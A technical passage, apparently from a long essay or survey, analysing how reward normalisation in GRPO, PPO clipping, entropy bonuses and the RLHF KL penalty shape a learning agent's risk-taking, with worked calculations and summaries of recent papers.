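The division can also turn tiny differences into full-sized updates. If two answers are equally good but a reward model scores them 0.50 and 0.51, GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1, just as it would for scores of 0 and 1. Right-or-wrong rewards limit this effect because the smallest non-zero standard deviation in a group of eight is 0.33 (own calculation), whereas continuous rewards have no such minimum.

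Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) found a related problem in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*. When training with a critic, engineers often divide advantages by their standard deviation across a whole batch of questions. As a policy approaches the best one, its advantages should shrink, and so should the updates. The division keeps the advantages large, so errors in the critic's estimates continue to change the policy.

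They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. Removing the normalisation gave a similar reward in training and better scores on separate competition problems. On a set of about 40,300 problems the gain was modest, and they suggest this is because training had not fully converged.

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) tested whether prompts with little variation in reward are useful for training. They sorted prompts into four groups by reward variance and trained a separate model on each. The lower a group's reward variance, the worse its model performed. Training only on high-variance prompts raised GRPO's average success rate over four tasks by 3.7 percentage points and Dr. GRPO's by 0.8.

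The larger gain for GRPO is consistent with noise amplification, but the results varied too much between tasks to establish it. GRPO gained 9.0 points on a box-pushing puzzle and lost 3.0 on FrozenLake, a game in which the agent crosses slippery ice.

Random outcomes can also cause high reward variance. When Wang and colleagues made the movements in FrozenLake more random, selecting high-variance prompts helped up to 50 per cent randomness, but the advantage disappeared at 80 to 100 per cent. At those levels, much of the variance came from slipping on the ice and gave little information about which actions were better.

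### The costs of removing the division

Removing the division also has drawbacks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that removing it gives less weight to questions with only a few correct answers, which may be especially useful for learning. In Wang and colleagues' experiments without prompt selection, GRPO and Dr. GRPO performed about equally well on three tasks, but on FrozenLake GRPO's success rate was 70.9 per cent and Dr. GRPO's was 23.2 per cent. FrozenLake gives a reward only for success, so Dr. GRPO may have given rare successes too little weight, though the experiment did not isolate the cause.

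A model trained on several rewards at once can stop learning one of them. *GDPO* (2026) trained a small language model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. GRPO produced the correct format 76 per cent of the time, averaged over five runs. Without dividing rewards by their spread, it produced the correct format 0 per cent of the time, below the untrained model's 5 per cent, although accuracy fell by less than a point. GDPO, the paper's own method, normalises each reward separately and reached 81 per cent.

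*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) offers an explanation for the benefits of dividing by the standard deviation. It treats the variance of rewards on a question as an estimate of how quickly the policy gradient changes as the model learns. The division then gives smaller steps where the gradient changes quickly and larger ones where it changes slowly. The paper proves that this speeds up learning under certain assumptions, and finds that it helps most when questions differ in how quickly their gradients change and updates on one question interfere little with others.

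For the jackpot gamble, the same rule gives the smallest steps to groups that contain a jackpot. An engineer could avoid this distortion and still adapt the steps to each question by setting the divisor from earlier groups. The divisor would then not depend on whether the current group contains a jackpot, so the expected update would keep its direction (own calculation).

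## What does clipping in PPO do to unlikely actions?

Besides dividing rewards by their spread, GRPO limits how far one batch of data can change the policy. This limit, called clipping, comes from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method used to train robots and language models. Clipping restricts the relative change in an action's probability, so an unlikely action can gain very little probability from each batch.

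### The clipped objective

PPO collects a batch of data with the current policy and takes several gradient steps on it before collecting more. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, warn that reusing data in this way often causes destructively large changes to the policy. Their remedy uses the ratio ρ, which is an action's probability under the policy in training divided by its probability when the agent collected the data. For each action in the batch, PPO maximises

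min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here A is the advantage, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest limit. The usual ε of 0.2 gives limits of 0.8 and 1.2. The table shows how the objective changes the action's probability.

| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | raises it | raises it | no effect |
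| Negative | no effect | lowers it | lowers it |

If the advantage is positive and the ratio is above 1.2, the objective stays at 1.2A, so raising the action's probability further does not increase it. If the ratio is 0.5, the minimum is 0.5A, not 0.8A, so raising the probability still increases the objective. Clipping therefore removes the benefit of changing a probability only when it has already moved past the clipping limit in the direction that would improve the objective.

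Schulman and colleagues compared several limits on policy updates in seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 scored 0.82, and training without a limit scored −0.39.

### Why clipping is not a hard limit

On the first gradient step after the agent collects data, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect. If that step is large, it can move an action's ratio far past the limit, as a single jackpot does in the earlier policy-gradient example. Clipping then removes the gradient that would raise the action's probability further, but it doesn't bring the probability back down. In a neural network, steps on other actions can also push a ratio past its limit, because all actions share the same parameters.

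Language models are a partial exception to the rule that clipping has no effect on the first step. Engineers often use one program to generate answers and another to train the model. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two programs can calculate different probabilities from identical parameters. The ratio between these probabilities varies most for unlikely tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so clipping can affect these tokens from the start.

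### How slowly a rare option gains ground

With ε at 0.2, clipping removes the incentive to raise an action's probability above 0.012 if it began at 0.01, or above 0.6 if it began at 0.5. If it began at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which is higher than any probability can be, so the upper limit never applies.

Suppose an option's probability starts at 0.01 and grows by 20 per cent of its current value with every batch in which the option appears. It needs 22 such batches to pass 0.5. If each batch contains eight choices, the option appears in about 8 per cent of batches at first. If the other batches leave its probability unchanged, passing 0.5 takes about 85 batches on average (own calculation).

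The calculation is the same whether the rare option is risky or safe, provided it does better than the alternative whenever the agent tries it. An agent that gambles 99 per cent of the time will be slow to adopt a better sure payoff, just as an agent with the opposite habit will be slow to adopt a gamble. The jackpot gamble would take far longer than 85 batches to adopt, because 99 plays in 100 pay nothing.

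A rare option can also become more likely when PPO lowers the probability of the common one. An option at 0.99 can fall to 0.792 before it reaches the lower limit, which would leave 0.208 for the other option if there were only two. But if the rare option produces the only good result in a group of eight, this indirect effect is initially about a hundredth as strong as the direct one (own calculation). The estimate of 85 batches does not include it.

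### Opposite effects on entropy

Most research on clipping in language models measures entropy, which is how evenly a policy spreads its probability over actions. A policy that always takes the same action has an entropy of 0. With two actions, an even split has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split has 0.06 (own calculation). In entropy collapse, a model's entropy falls rapidly early in training, and its answers to a question become nearly identical.

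*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) separates the effects of the two limits. Clip-low discards an update when the advantage is negative and the ratio is below the lower limit, and clip-high discards one when the advantage is positive and the ratio is above the upper limit. To a first approximation, the change in entropy is the effect the rewards would have without clipping, plus the effects of clip-low and clip-high.

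To isolate clipping, Park and colleagues consider rewards that are random and unrelated to the model's answers. The rewards then have no effect on average, which leaves the two clipping terms. For the natural policy gradient, their result is

change in entropy ≈ c × [p_low × (S_low − H) − p_high × (S_high − H)]

The surprise of an action is −log of its probability, so unlikely actions have high surprise. H is the policy's current entropy, which is its average surprise, and c is a positive constant. S_low is the average surprise of the actions below the lower limit, and p_low is the chance that the policy picks one of them. S_high and p_high are the same quantities for actions above the upper limit.

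If the actions outside the limits are less likely than usual, both differences in the formula are positive. Clip-low then raises entropy by stopping unlikely actions from becoming less likely, while clip-high lowers entropy by stopping them from becoming more likely.

This condition usually holds in pretrained language models, because they often give one token most of the probability. A token with a probability of 0.9 cannot rise by 20 per cent, so only less likely tokens can exceed the upper limit. A small rise in the top token's probability can also greatly reduce that of the others. If it rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the combined probability of the other tokens halves. Park and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gave its top token a probability of at least 0.9 at 78 per cent of the positions they checked before training, and at 92 per cent after 360 training steps.

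As a control, they trained a model with random initial weights, whose probabilities were nearly uniform. Its entropy stayed almost constant. This fits the theory, but the control is weak because clipping almost never happened at the standard setting. Even after they narrowed the clipping range to within 0.02 of 1, entropy varied by only about 0.00005, whether or not they switched off one of the limits.

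### Experiments with the two limits

Park and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct random rewards for its answers to GSM8K problems. With both clipping limits set at 0.2, the model's entropy fell. Tightening the lower limit raised entropy, and tightening the upper limit reduced it. Entropy also fell in small Llama and OLMo models when the two limits were equal.

Their most controlled experiment used Qwen2.5-3B and real rewards. They took one ordinary training step, copied the model and its optimiser state, and then took the second step with neither limit, one, or both. Averaged over 18 combinations of model checkpoint and data, clip-low raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006, and clip-high reduced it by about 0.0015. The changes are small because they come from a single step, but the limits must have caused them because everything else was identical.

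A longer experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems and tested it on four other sets. The table gives average percentages over three training runs.

| Limits | Problems with at least one correct answer in 32 | Answers correct on average |
|---|---|---|
| Both at 0.2 | 53.5 | 38.0 |
| No upper limit | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| No lower limit | 50.2 | 35.6 |

Removing the upper limit made the model more likely to get at least one of its 32 attempts right but hardly changed its average accuracy. The drop after removing the lower limit is less certain, because results varied by several points between runs.

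Entropy collapse also has causes other than clipping. In a similar experiment with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, entropy fell under real rewards even without an upper clipping limit. The same setting had raised entropy in the 1.5B model under random rewards. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to the real rewards, which make incorrect lines of reasoning less likely.

### Raising the upper limit

*DAPO* (2025) had already proposed raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaving the lower one at 0.8. Its developers had noticed that the tokens above the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. They kept the lower limit because loosening it would push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero. Park and colleagues' later results agree with this reasoning.

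The wider limit lets an action's probability rise from 0.01 to 0.0128 in one batch, instead of to 0.012. An action that gained the maximum in every batch would pass 0.5 after 16 batches instead of 22 (own calculation). In the DAPO experiments, the change increased entropy, and the score on a set of competition problems rose from 36 to 38. The developers added their techniques one after another, so the two-point gain may depend on the order. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also found that the wider limit reduced entropy collapse, as did two other remedies.

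Qi and colleagues argue that DAPO still limits the wrong measure, the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, far outside the limits, although it moves less than 1 per cent of the total probability. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 19 per cent but stays within the limits. Their method, DPPO, limits an estimate of how much the whole distribution has changed, and outperformed GRPO in their tests. *BandPO* (2026) replaces the fixed limits with ones that depend on the action's probability.

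How much a rare action's probability can rise depends heavily on how the change in policy is measured. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. A limit on KL divergence that allowed one action's probability to rise from 0.5 to 0.6 would allow another's to rise from 0.01 to about 0.045 (own calculation).

However, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that lower entropy alone does not guarantee better or worse performance. They also found that clipping under random rewards reduces entropy but gives the model no useful information about which answers are correct. These results contradict an earlier suggestion that clipping explains why some Qwen models improve at mathematics when trained on random rewards.

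### When lower entropy means caution

None of these entropy experiments gave a model a choice between gambles. We cannot infer a model's risk attitude from entropy alone, because an agent that gambles 10 per cent of the time has the same entropy as one that gambles 90 per cent of the time. The experiments also average entropy over all the tokens in an answer, so entropy could fall because a model words its answers more uniformly, even if it gambles just as often.

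If entropy falls in the choice itself, the agent usually moves towards the option it already favours. It becomes more cautious if it mostly takes the sure payoff, and more risk-seeking if it mostly gambles. The initial preference could come from pretraining or early luck, such as a run of misses in the jackpot gamble. Clip-high then slows any rise in the probability of the option the agent now rarely chooses.

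Clipping reduces the effect of large payoffs, so it can also teach an agent to avoid the jackpot gamble, which the plain policy gradient makes more likely on average. If PPO takes enough small steps on each batch to reach the clipping limits, a jackpot raises the gamble's probability by at most a fifth, and a miss lowers it by a fifth.

Suppose a batch contains 32 plays of the gamble, the baseline is 1 and the agent starts with a 0.5 probability of gambling. About 72 per cent of such batches contain no jackpot, and the probability falls to 0.4. In the others it rises to 0.6, so on average it falls by about 9 per cent of its starting value. With 100 plays per batch, it rises by about 5 per cent on average. For the gamble with rare large losses, these changes are reversed, so small batches push the agent towards a bad gamble (own calculation). When training takes only a few small steps, the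 ratios may never reach the clipping limits, in which case the size of the payoff still matters.

### The nearest direct test

None of the papers discussed here tests these predictions on a gamble. The closest experiment, in *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019), used three levers with fixed rewards of 1, 0.5 and −50. The paper first analyses a simplified version of PPO that multiplies the chosen action's probability by 1.2 after any positive reward and by 0.8 after any negative one. If the agent starts with probabilities of 20, 60 and 20 per cent, the best lever's expected probability falls to 17.6 per cent after one update and to about 0.1 per cent after six. The second-best lever gains probability because the agent chooses it more often and each reward adds more to its probability.

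Wang and colleagues then trained agents from random starting policies, with ten runs per method. PPO got stuck on a worse option in 30 per cent of runs, and in 20 per cent of runs on a similar task with a continuous range of actions. The plain policy gradient found the best option, so they attribute PPO's failures to clipping. Their own method, which widens the clipping limits for unlikely actions, succeeded in almost all runs.

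The experiment used fixed rewards, so it shows that PPO can lock in an initial preference but not whether PPO favours safe or risky options. The failure in the simplified version also depends on the baseline. With a baseline between 0.5 and 1, the second-best lever would have a negative advantage, and the best lever's expected probability would rise from 20 to 24.8 per cent after one update (own calculation).

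## Does an entropy bonus make an agent seek risk or avoid it?

Clipping changes a policy's entropy as a side effect, but many engineers reward entropy deliberately to keep the agent trying different actions. This bonus changes how the agent values having many options and being in situations where only a few actions are good. In one mathematical formulation, it also makes the agent strongly prefer gambles.

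### The soft value

The entropy of a policy π in a given situation is

H(π) = −Σₐ π(a) log π(a)

Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, also called maximum entropy reinforcement learning, maximises expected reward plus α times the policy's entropy at every step. The temperature α sets how much reward the agent will give up to behave more randomly.

Take a single choice in which action a has an average return of Q(a). The agent needs the policy that maximises Σₐ π(a)Q(a) + αH(π). Define

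p(a) = exp(Q(a)/α) / Z, where Z = Σₐ exp(Q(a)/α)

Taking logarithms gives Q(a) = α log p(a) + α log Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

α log Z − α × (KL divergence of π from p)

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is 0 only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore p itself, and its value is

V = α log Σₐ exp(Q(a)/α)

Researchers call V the soft value because it is a smoothed version of the maximum. In a choice between the jackpot gamble and the sure 1 at a temperature of 0.5, the best policy takes the gamble 73 per cent of the time. The soft value of the choice is 1.66, the sum of an average reward of 1.37 and an entropy bonus of 0.29 (own calculation).

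### Paying to keep options open

If a state has n actions that are all worth Q, the sum is n × exp(Q/α), so the soft value is Q + α log n. The agent will therefore give up as much as α log n in reward to reach a state with n equally good actions instead of a state with one.

Suppose an agent can take a certain reward of 1, which ends the task, or enter a room with ten levers that each give a reward of 0. At a temperature of 0.5, the room has a soft value of 0.5 × log 10, or 1.15, and the agent enters it 58 per cent of the time (own calculation). The levers involve no chance, so this is a preference for having more options, unrelated to outcome risk. Replacing one button with ten identical copies would have the same effect. If a risky option led to more choices than the safe one, an experimenter could easily mistake this preference for risk seeking.

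The bonus also rewards an agent for putting off the end of a task. In Sutton and Barto's cliff walk, each step gives a reward of −1. At a temperature of 1, choosing evenly among three safe directions adds an entropy bonus of 1.10 per step, which outweighs the penalty, so the agent gains more by wandering than by reaching the goal (own calculation).

A designer can remove the extra value of having more actions by measuring randomness relative to a uniform choice among the available actions. This subtracts α log n from the soft value of a state with n actions, so the room of ten worthless levers is worth 0 again. If a state has one good action and nine very bad ones, it is then worth α log 10 less than the good action.

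### Two ways of treating chance

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives the entropy bonus from a problem in statistics. The model labels each step "optimal" or "not optimal", and the probability of "optimal" is the exponential of the reward. An algorithm then calculates which actions the agent probably took, given that every step was optimal. If there is a temperature α, the algorithm divides the reward by α before taking the exponential.

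If actions have certain consequences, this calculation leads to the soft value above. If the next state s′ depends on chance, exact inference gives

Q(s, a) = r + α log E[exp(V(s′)/α)]

The second term is the exponential certainty equivalent from earlier, applied to chance outcomes, with the sign that makes an agent risk-seeking. Levine warns that a single very good outcome can dominate this value, even if other likely outcomes are extremely bad.

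The reason is that a good result is evidence of luck as well as of good choices. At a temperature of 50, the jackpot gamble is worth

50 × log(0.99 + 0.01 × exp(150/50)) = 8.7

although its average payoff is 1.5. Given that the step was "optimal", the probability of a jackpot rises from 1 to 17 per cent. With those odds the gamble would average 25.3, and the formula subtracts 16.6 for the departure from the true odds (own calculation). As Levine explains, exact inference in effect lets the agent influence chance at a cost, and such an agent would choose to remove rare disasters. At the same temperature, exact inference values the earlier gamble with rare large losses at 1.52, more than the sure 1, although that gamble averages only 0.5 (own calculation).

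The usual remedy is to hold the probabilities of chance events at their true values and adjust only the policy. Levine shows that this is a form of variational inference, which looks for the closest match to a distribution within a restricted family. The value of an action becomes

Q(s, a) = r + E[V(s′)]

This version takes a plain average over chance outcomes and uses the soft maximum only for the agent's own actions, so the jackpot gamble is worth 1.5 at every temperature. The table compares the two versions in a choice between the jackpot gamble and the sure 1 (own calculation).

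| Temperature | Value of the gamble, exact inference | Chance of gambling, exact inference | Chance of gambling, variational version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 145.4 | over 99.9% | 62.2% |
| 10 | 103.9 | over 99.9% | 51.2% |
| 50 | 8.7 | 53.9% | 50.2% |
| 500 | 1.7 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Lowering the temperature makes the variational agent behave more like an ordinary agent that compares gambles by their average outcomes, but it makes the exact-inference agent more risk-seeking, because that agent then values each gamble closer to its best possible outcome.

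An agent using the variational version also passes Haupt and Narayanan's test of risk neutrality, because it chooses actions with equal averages equally often. But an agent using exact inference at a temperature of 1 chooses the fair bet over a sure 0 about 61 per cent of the time (own calculation).

Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, object to the remedy. They argue that if the agent avoids gambling only by maximising a restricted version of the probability, then that probability was probably the wrong thing to maximise. Their objection is to the justification for the entropy bonus, so even if they are right, the variational version remains neutral about outcome risk.

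### Seeking uncertainty in order to learn

O'Donoghue's K-learning applies the same exponential formula to estimate uncertainty instead of outcome risk. It starts from the agent's beliefs about the average payoff of each action and gives each action the certainty equivalent

τ log E[exp(X/τ)]

where X is the uncertain average payoff. For a bell-curve belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this equals μ + σ²/(2τ).

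Suppose an agent has played the jackpot gamble 100 times and its belief about the average payoff is centred on the true value, 1.5. With τ = 2, K-learning values the gamble at 2.06. After 10,000 plays, the belief is much narrower and the value falls to 1.506. If the algorithm applied the same formula to the payoffs themselves, it would value the gamble at 140.8 no matter how much data it had (own calculation).

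K-learning then chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of these values divided by τ. An entropy bonus produces the same kind of random policy, but the justification is different. O'Donoghue proves that the logarithm of summed exponentials is an upper bound on the expected value of the best action. If an agent has independent beliefs about ten levers, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best lever is worth 1.54 on average. The tightest K-learning bound is 2.15 (own calculation).

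A room of ten untried levers is worth more than a room with one, because the agent can find out which lever is best. An ordinary entropy bonus also raises the value of a room of ten levers that the agent already knows to be equal. K-learning avoids this by lowering τ as the agent learns.

O'Donoghue shows that this optimism limits the total reward an agent loses while it learns. If an episode has L steps, the limit is within a factor of L of the best that any algorithm could guarantee, though the two guarantees rest on different assumptions. He notes that the related methods with a fixed entropy bonus have no such guarantee.

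### How a slip affects the value of a place

An entropy bonus can also make an agent cautious, for the same reason that Sarsa learned the longer path in the cliff walk, where its random moves could take it over the edge. Sarsa updates its estimate toward r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

An entropy-regularised learner uses almost the same target:

r + γ[Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′)]

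The extra term, the entropy bonus, is larger when the agent takes an unlikely action. Like Sarsa, this learner estimates the value of its own random behaviour. It can act more predictably where mistakes would lose a lot of reward, unlike the ε-greedy agent in the cliff walk, which makes random moves equally often everywhere.

Suppose a position has four directions, where three are equally good and the fourth is worse by c. The table shows how much lower the position's value is than if all four were equally good, for an agent that moves at random one time in ten and for an entropy-regularised agent at a temperature of 1 (own calculation).

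| Extra cost of the bad direction (c) | Loss with random moves one time in ten | Loss with an entropy bonus | Chance of a slip with an entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.17 | 10.9% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.002% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.29 | almost 0 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 0.29 | almost 0 |

With random moves at a fixed rate, the loss grows in proportion to the penalty for a slip. With an entropy bonus, the loss levels off at log(4/3), or 0.29, because the agent stops moving in the bad direction and gives up only the entropy it would have provided. The entropy bonus therefore makes the agent more cautious about minor slips than fixed-rate random moves do, but much less cautious about disasters.

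Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, observed this adjustment in a simulated navigation task. The agent had to cross a flat area without entering certain penalized regions. Its policy had low entropy near those regions at the start of the route and higher entropy later. When the researchers added an obstacle that was absent in training, the agent often found a way round it, while a standard agent always hit it. Adding a constant amount of noise to the standard agent's moves helped it get past the obstacle but also sent it into the penalized regions.

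Sarsa loses its caution as its random moves become rarer. An entropy-regularised agent does so only if the temperature falls towards 0. At a fixed temperature, its preferences stay distorted however much data it collects.

### Hedging against an unknown reward

Random behaviour can protect an agent when the designer is unsure of the reward. Eysenbach and Levine prove that, at a temperature of 1, the entropy-regularised objective equals the average reward the agent's policy would receive if an adversary saw the policy and then picked the worst reward function for it from a certain set. The set contains one reward function for every policy q, which adds −log q(a) to the original reward of each action a.

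In their example, two levers give rewards of 2 and 1. Subtracting log 2 from every reward in the set brings the original rewards into the set without changing which policy is best. The adversary can then lower one lever's reward by up to 0.69, but only by raising the other's. An agent that always pulls the first lever may get as little as 1.31. The entropy-regularised policy pulls it 73 per cent of the time and averages at least 1.62 whatever the adversary does. But it averages only 1.73 on the original rewards, compared with 2 for always pulling the first lever (own calculation).

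A second result concerns an agent that doesn't know the goal and has to keep trying until it succeeds, without remembering what it has tried. Eysenbach and Levine give the example of a cookie hidden in one of two jars. An agent that always looks in the same jar may never find it. They prove that the agent needs the fewest tries on average if it chooses each option with probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. Entropy-regularised learning produces this behaviour if the reward is half the logarithm of that chance. If the cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.8, the agent should look there two times out of three, and will need 1.8 tries on average. An agent that could remember where it had looked would try the left jar and then the right, and would need only 1.2 tries on average (own calculation).

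In both cases the agent spreads its choices because it does not know which reward it will face. This is a form of caution, but it doesn't make the agent avoid outcome risk. For example, in a choice between the fair bet and a sure 0, the policy that does best against the adversary takes each option half the time.

Eysenbach and Levine's later paper extends the result to changes in the environment, such as a heavier robot or a moved target. This guarantee requires the designer to replace the reward with a more pessimistic one that has two terms, neither of which is in the ordinary entropy bonus. The first is the logarithm of the original reward, divided by the number of steps. A logarithm bends downwards, like the square root in the earlier example, so this term favours steady rewards over variable ones. The second term rewards the agent for going where the next state is hard to predict, since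 an adversary would find such a policy harder to exploit.

In their experiments, entropy-regularised agents trained on ordinary rewards still coped well with changes to the task. In one task, a robot arm had to insert a peg into a hole, and the researchers searched for the worst place to move the hole. Both the entropy-regularised and the standard agent succeeded almost every time after small shifts. Only the entropy-regularised agent did so after shifts of 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and neither agent managed larger ones. The entropy-regularised agent had learned many routes to the hole, while the standard agent had learned only one. In another task, the researchers pushed an object aside partway through, and only the agent trained with the highest temperature could handle large pushes.

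### When the bonus leads training astray

An entropy bonus can make an agent prefer guaranteed failure when a task requires great precision. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example in which the only randomness is the agent's own. The agent first picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state, and any other number leads to a bad one. The agent then picks a second number. In the good state, a number within 0.1 of zero gives a reward of 1, and any other number gives −20. In the bad state, every number gives −1.

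An agent that maximises reward should go to the good state and pick a number near zero. At a temperature of 1, however, the agent favours the bad state, which has a soft value of −0.304, compared with −0.603 for the good state. Only a tenth of the numbers are acceptable in the good state, so going there lowers the agent's entropy by log 10, or 2.30, but raises its reward by only 2. The agent favours the good state if the temperature falls below about 0.87 (own calculation).

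The agent avoids the good state because it would have to behave predictably there. Once in that state, the best entropy-regularised policy would incur the −20 penalty less than once in 100 million tries, so making the penalty ten or a hundred times larger would hardly change the soft value (own calculation).

Zhang and colleagues trained soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used entropy-regularised algorithm, on this example. It went to the bad state almost every time, while PPO without an entropy bonus learned to go to the good one. A policy that followed the soft values exactly would choose the bad state only 57 per cent of the time (own calculation), so those values alone do not explain SAC's result. SAC's policy had to follow a bell curve, whose single peak kept it from splitting its choices freely between the two halves. The policy also became very narrow in the good state, which lowered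 that state's soft value further.

They also prove that, for any task with a continuous range of actions, adding specific states can make the best entropy-regularised policy as bad as the worst policy in the original task, without changing what the best ordinary policy earns. Because they design these states for this purpose, the proof shows how large the damage can be but not how often it occurs in practice.

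The experiments suggest it does occur. With five random seeds per task, SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a realistic simulated drone and controlling a four-legged robot. With simplified physics, SAC learned to fly the drone. But SAC did better than PPO on three other tasks, including one where the agent had to get round a wall to reach a goal. PPO approached the wall, which earned some reward, and stopped exploring before it found the way round.

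SAC and PPO differ in many ways besides the entropy bonus, so the difference in their scores could have another cause. Zhang and colleagues tested the bonus more directly by training a second network on SAC's data to learn values without it. When the vehicle was about to leave its path, these ordinary values were higher for steering back and braking, while the soft values were higher for an action that took it further off course. They then changed SAC to use the ordinary values wherever the two sets differed greatly, which improved its control of both the vehicle and the drone. Adjusting the temperature automatically, as many engineers do, helped on some of the difficult tasks but did not bring SAC up to PPO's level.

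None of these experiments varied the riskiness of outcomes while keeping their averages fixed. They support the claim that an entropy bonus can steer an agent away from tasks that require precision, which may look like risk aversion if the precise option is also the one where mistakes bring large penalties.

Switching off the randomness after training doesn't remove the effect. Eysenbach and Levine point out that many researchers train an agent with an entropy bonus and then test a version that always takes its preferred action. This version no longer benefits from entropy, but its values still include the bonus, much as the frozen Sarsa agent's values still reflect its random moves. In the small example above, an agent that always followed the higher soft value would go to the bad state every time and receive −1. It could instead receive 1, because it could now pick a number near zero without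 risk of a slip (own calculation).

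## How does a penalty for leaving a reference policy shape risk-taking?

An entropy bonus pulls an agent towards choosing at random. Engineers who train language models more often use a penalty that pulls the agent towards a reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Like the bonus, this penalty makes the agent value variety among its options. It also preserves the reference policy's habits, which may include taking or refusing gambles.

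### The best policy under the penalty

The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from people's judgements and a language model then learns to score well with it. Training maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy being trained, π_ref is the reference policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Nearly all RLHF for language models uses this objective, according to *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025).

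The best policy follows by the same steps as the soft value. Define

p(a) = π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z, where Z = E_ref[exp(r/β)]

E_ref is the average over the reference policy's choices. The objective then becomes

β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ p)

The best policy is therefore p, the reference policy reweighted by exponentiated reward, and its value is

V = β log E_ref[exp(r/β)]

If one answer's reward is higher than another's by β, training multiplies the odds of the first over the second by 2.72. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces this result through physics and control theory and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. When the reference policy is uniform, the penalty becomes the entropy bonus, with entropy measured relative to that of a uniform choice.

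Reweighting the reference policy cannot give any probability to an option that the reference policy never takes. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* that the KL divergence is infinite for any policy that takes such an option. The trained policy will therefore never gamble if the reference policy never does, however large the payoff.

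### Why the agent values variety

When β is large compared with the spread of rewards, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β + r²/(2β²). Averaging this, taking the logarithm and multiplying by β gives

V ≈ mean + variance/(2β)

The mean and variance are those of the reward under the reference policy, and the expression has the form of a risk-seeking certainty equivalent. But r(a) is the average reward of action a, so the variance measures how much average reward differs between actions. It doesn't include chance variation in the payoff of a single action.

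The two fixed levers give rewards of 1 and −1, and the reference policy pulls each half the time. At β = 5, the best policy pulls the better lever 60 per cent of the time, which raises the average reward from 0 to 0.197. The penalty cancels about half of that gain, leaving a value of 0.099, close to the approximation of 0.1. If a single lever offers the fair bet instead, the agent has nothing to choose between, and the value is 0 at every β (own calculation).

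The extra value therefore comes from reward that the agent actually earns by choosing well. An agent without a penalty would value the two fixed levers at 1, so the penalty reduces how much the agent values choice. The penalized agent can still look like a gambler, because at β = 1 it values the two levers at 0.43 and will give up a sure 0.4 to reach them.

Zhao and colleagues derive the corresponding formula for tasks with several steps. As in the variational version of the entropy bonus, the value of an action uses a plain average over chance events, so the agent stays neutral about outcome risk at every step.

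A language model that writes a single answer may face no outcome risk. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes such a model as an agent whose actions have deterministic results, because each token is added to the text, and whose reward depends only on the finished text. All the spread in the reference model's scores is then choice spread. Outcome risk arises when, for example, the model trades shares or waits for another person's reply.

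### When chance outcomes are reweighted too

It makes no difference by itself whether a designer compares single actions or whole trajectories, meaning complete records of what the agent did and what happened. Chance events have the same probabilities under both policies, so these probabilities cancel out and the KL divergence between trajectories is the sum of the divergences at each action.

The result does change if the optimisation can also alter the probabilities of chance events. The formula for V then averages exp(return/β) over chance outcomes as well as choices, which gives the same exponential certainty equivalent as exact inference. If the reference policy chooses the jackpot gamble and the sure 1 equally often, the variance between the two options' expected payoffs is 0.06, but the variance across all payoffs is about 111. At β = 500, including chance raises the value of the choice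 from 1.25 to 1.37 (own calculation).

An engineer could bring this about by accident by collecting trajectories from the reference policy, weighting each one by exp(return/β), and training a new policy to imitate the weighted collection. The new policy can't reproduce the luck in those trajectories, but it copies the choices that came before it. Suppose the agent chooses between a sure 1 and the gamble that usually pays 2 but loses 148 one time in 100, with β = 1 and a reference policy that picks each option half the time. An agent trained with the ordinary penalty takes this bad gamble 38 per cent of the time, while one trained to imitate the weighted trajectories takes it 73 per cent of the time (own calculation).

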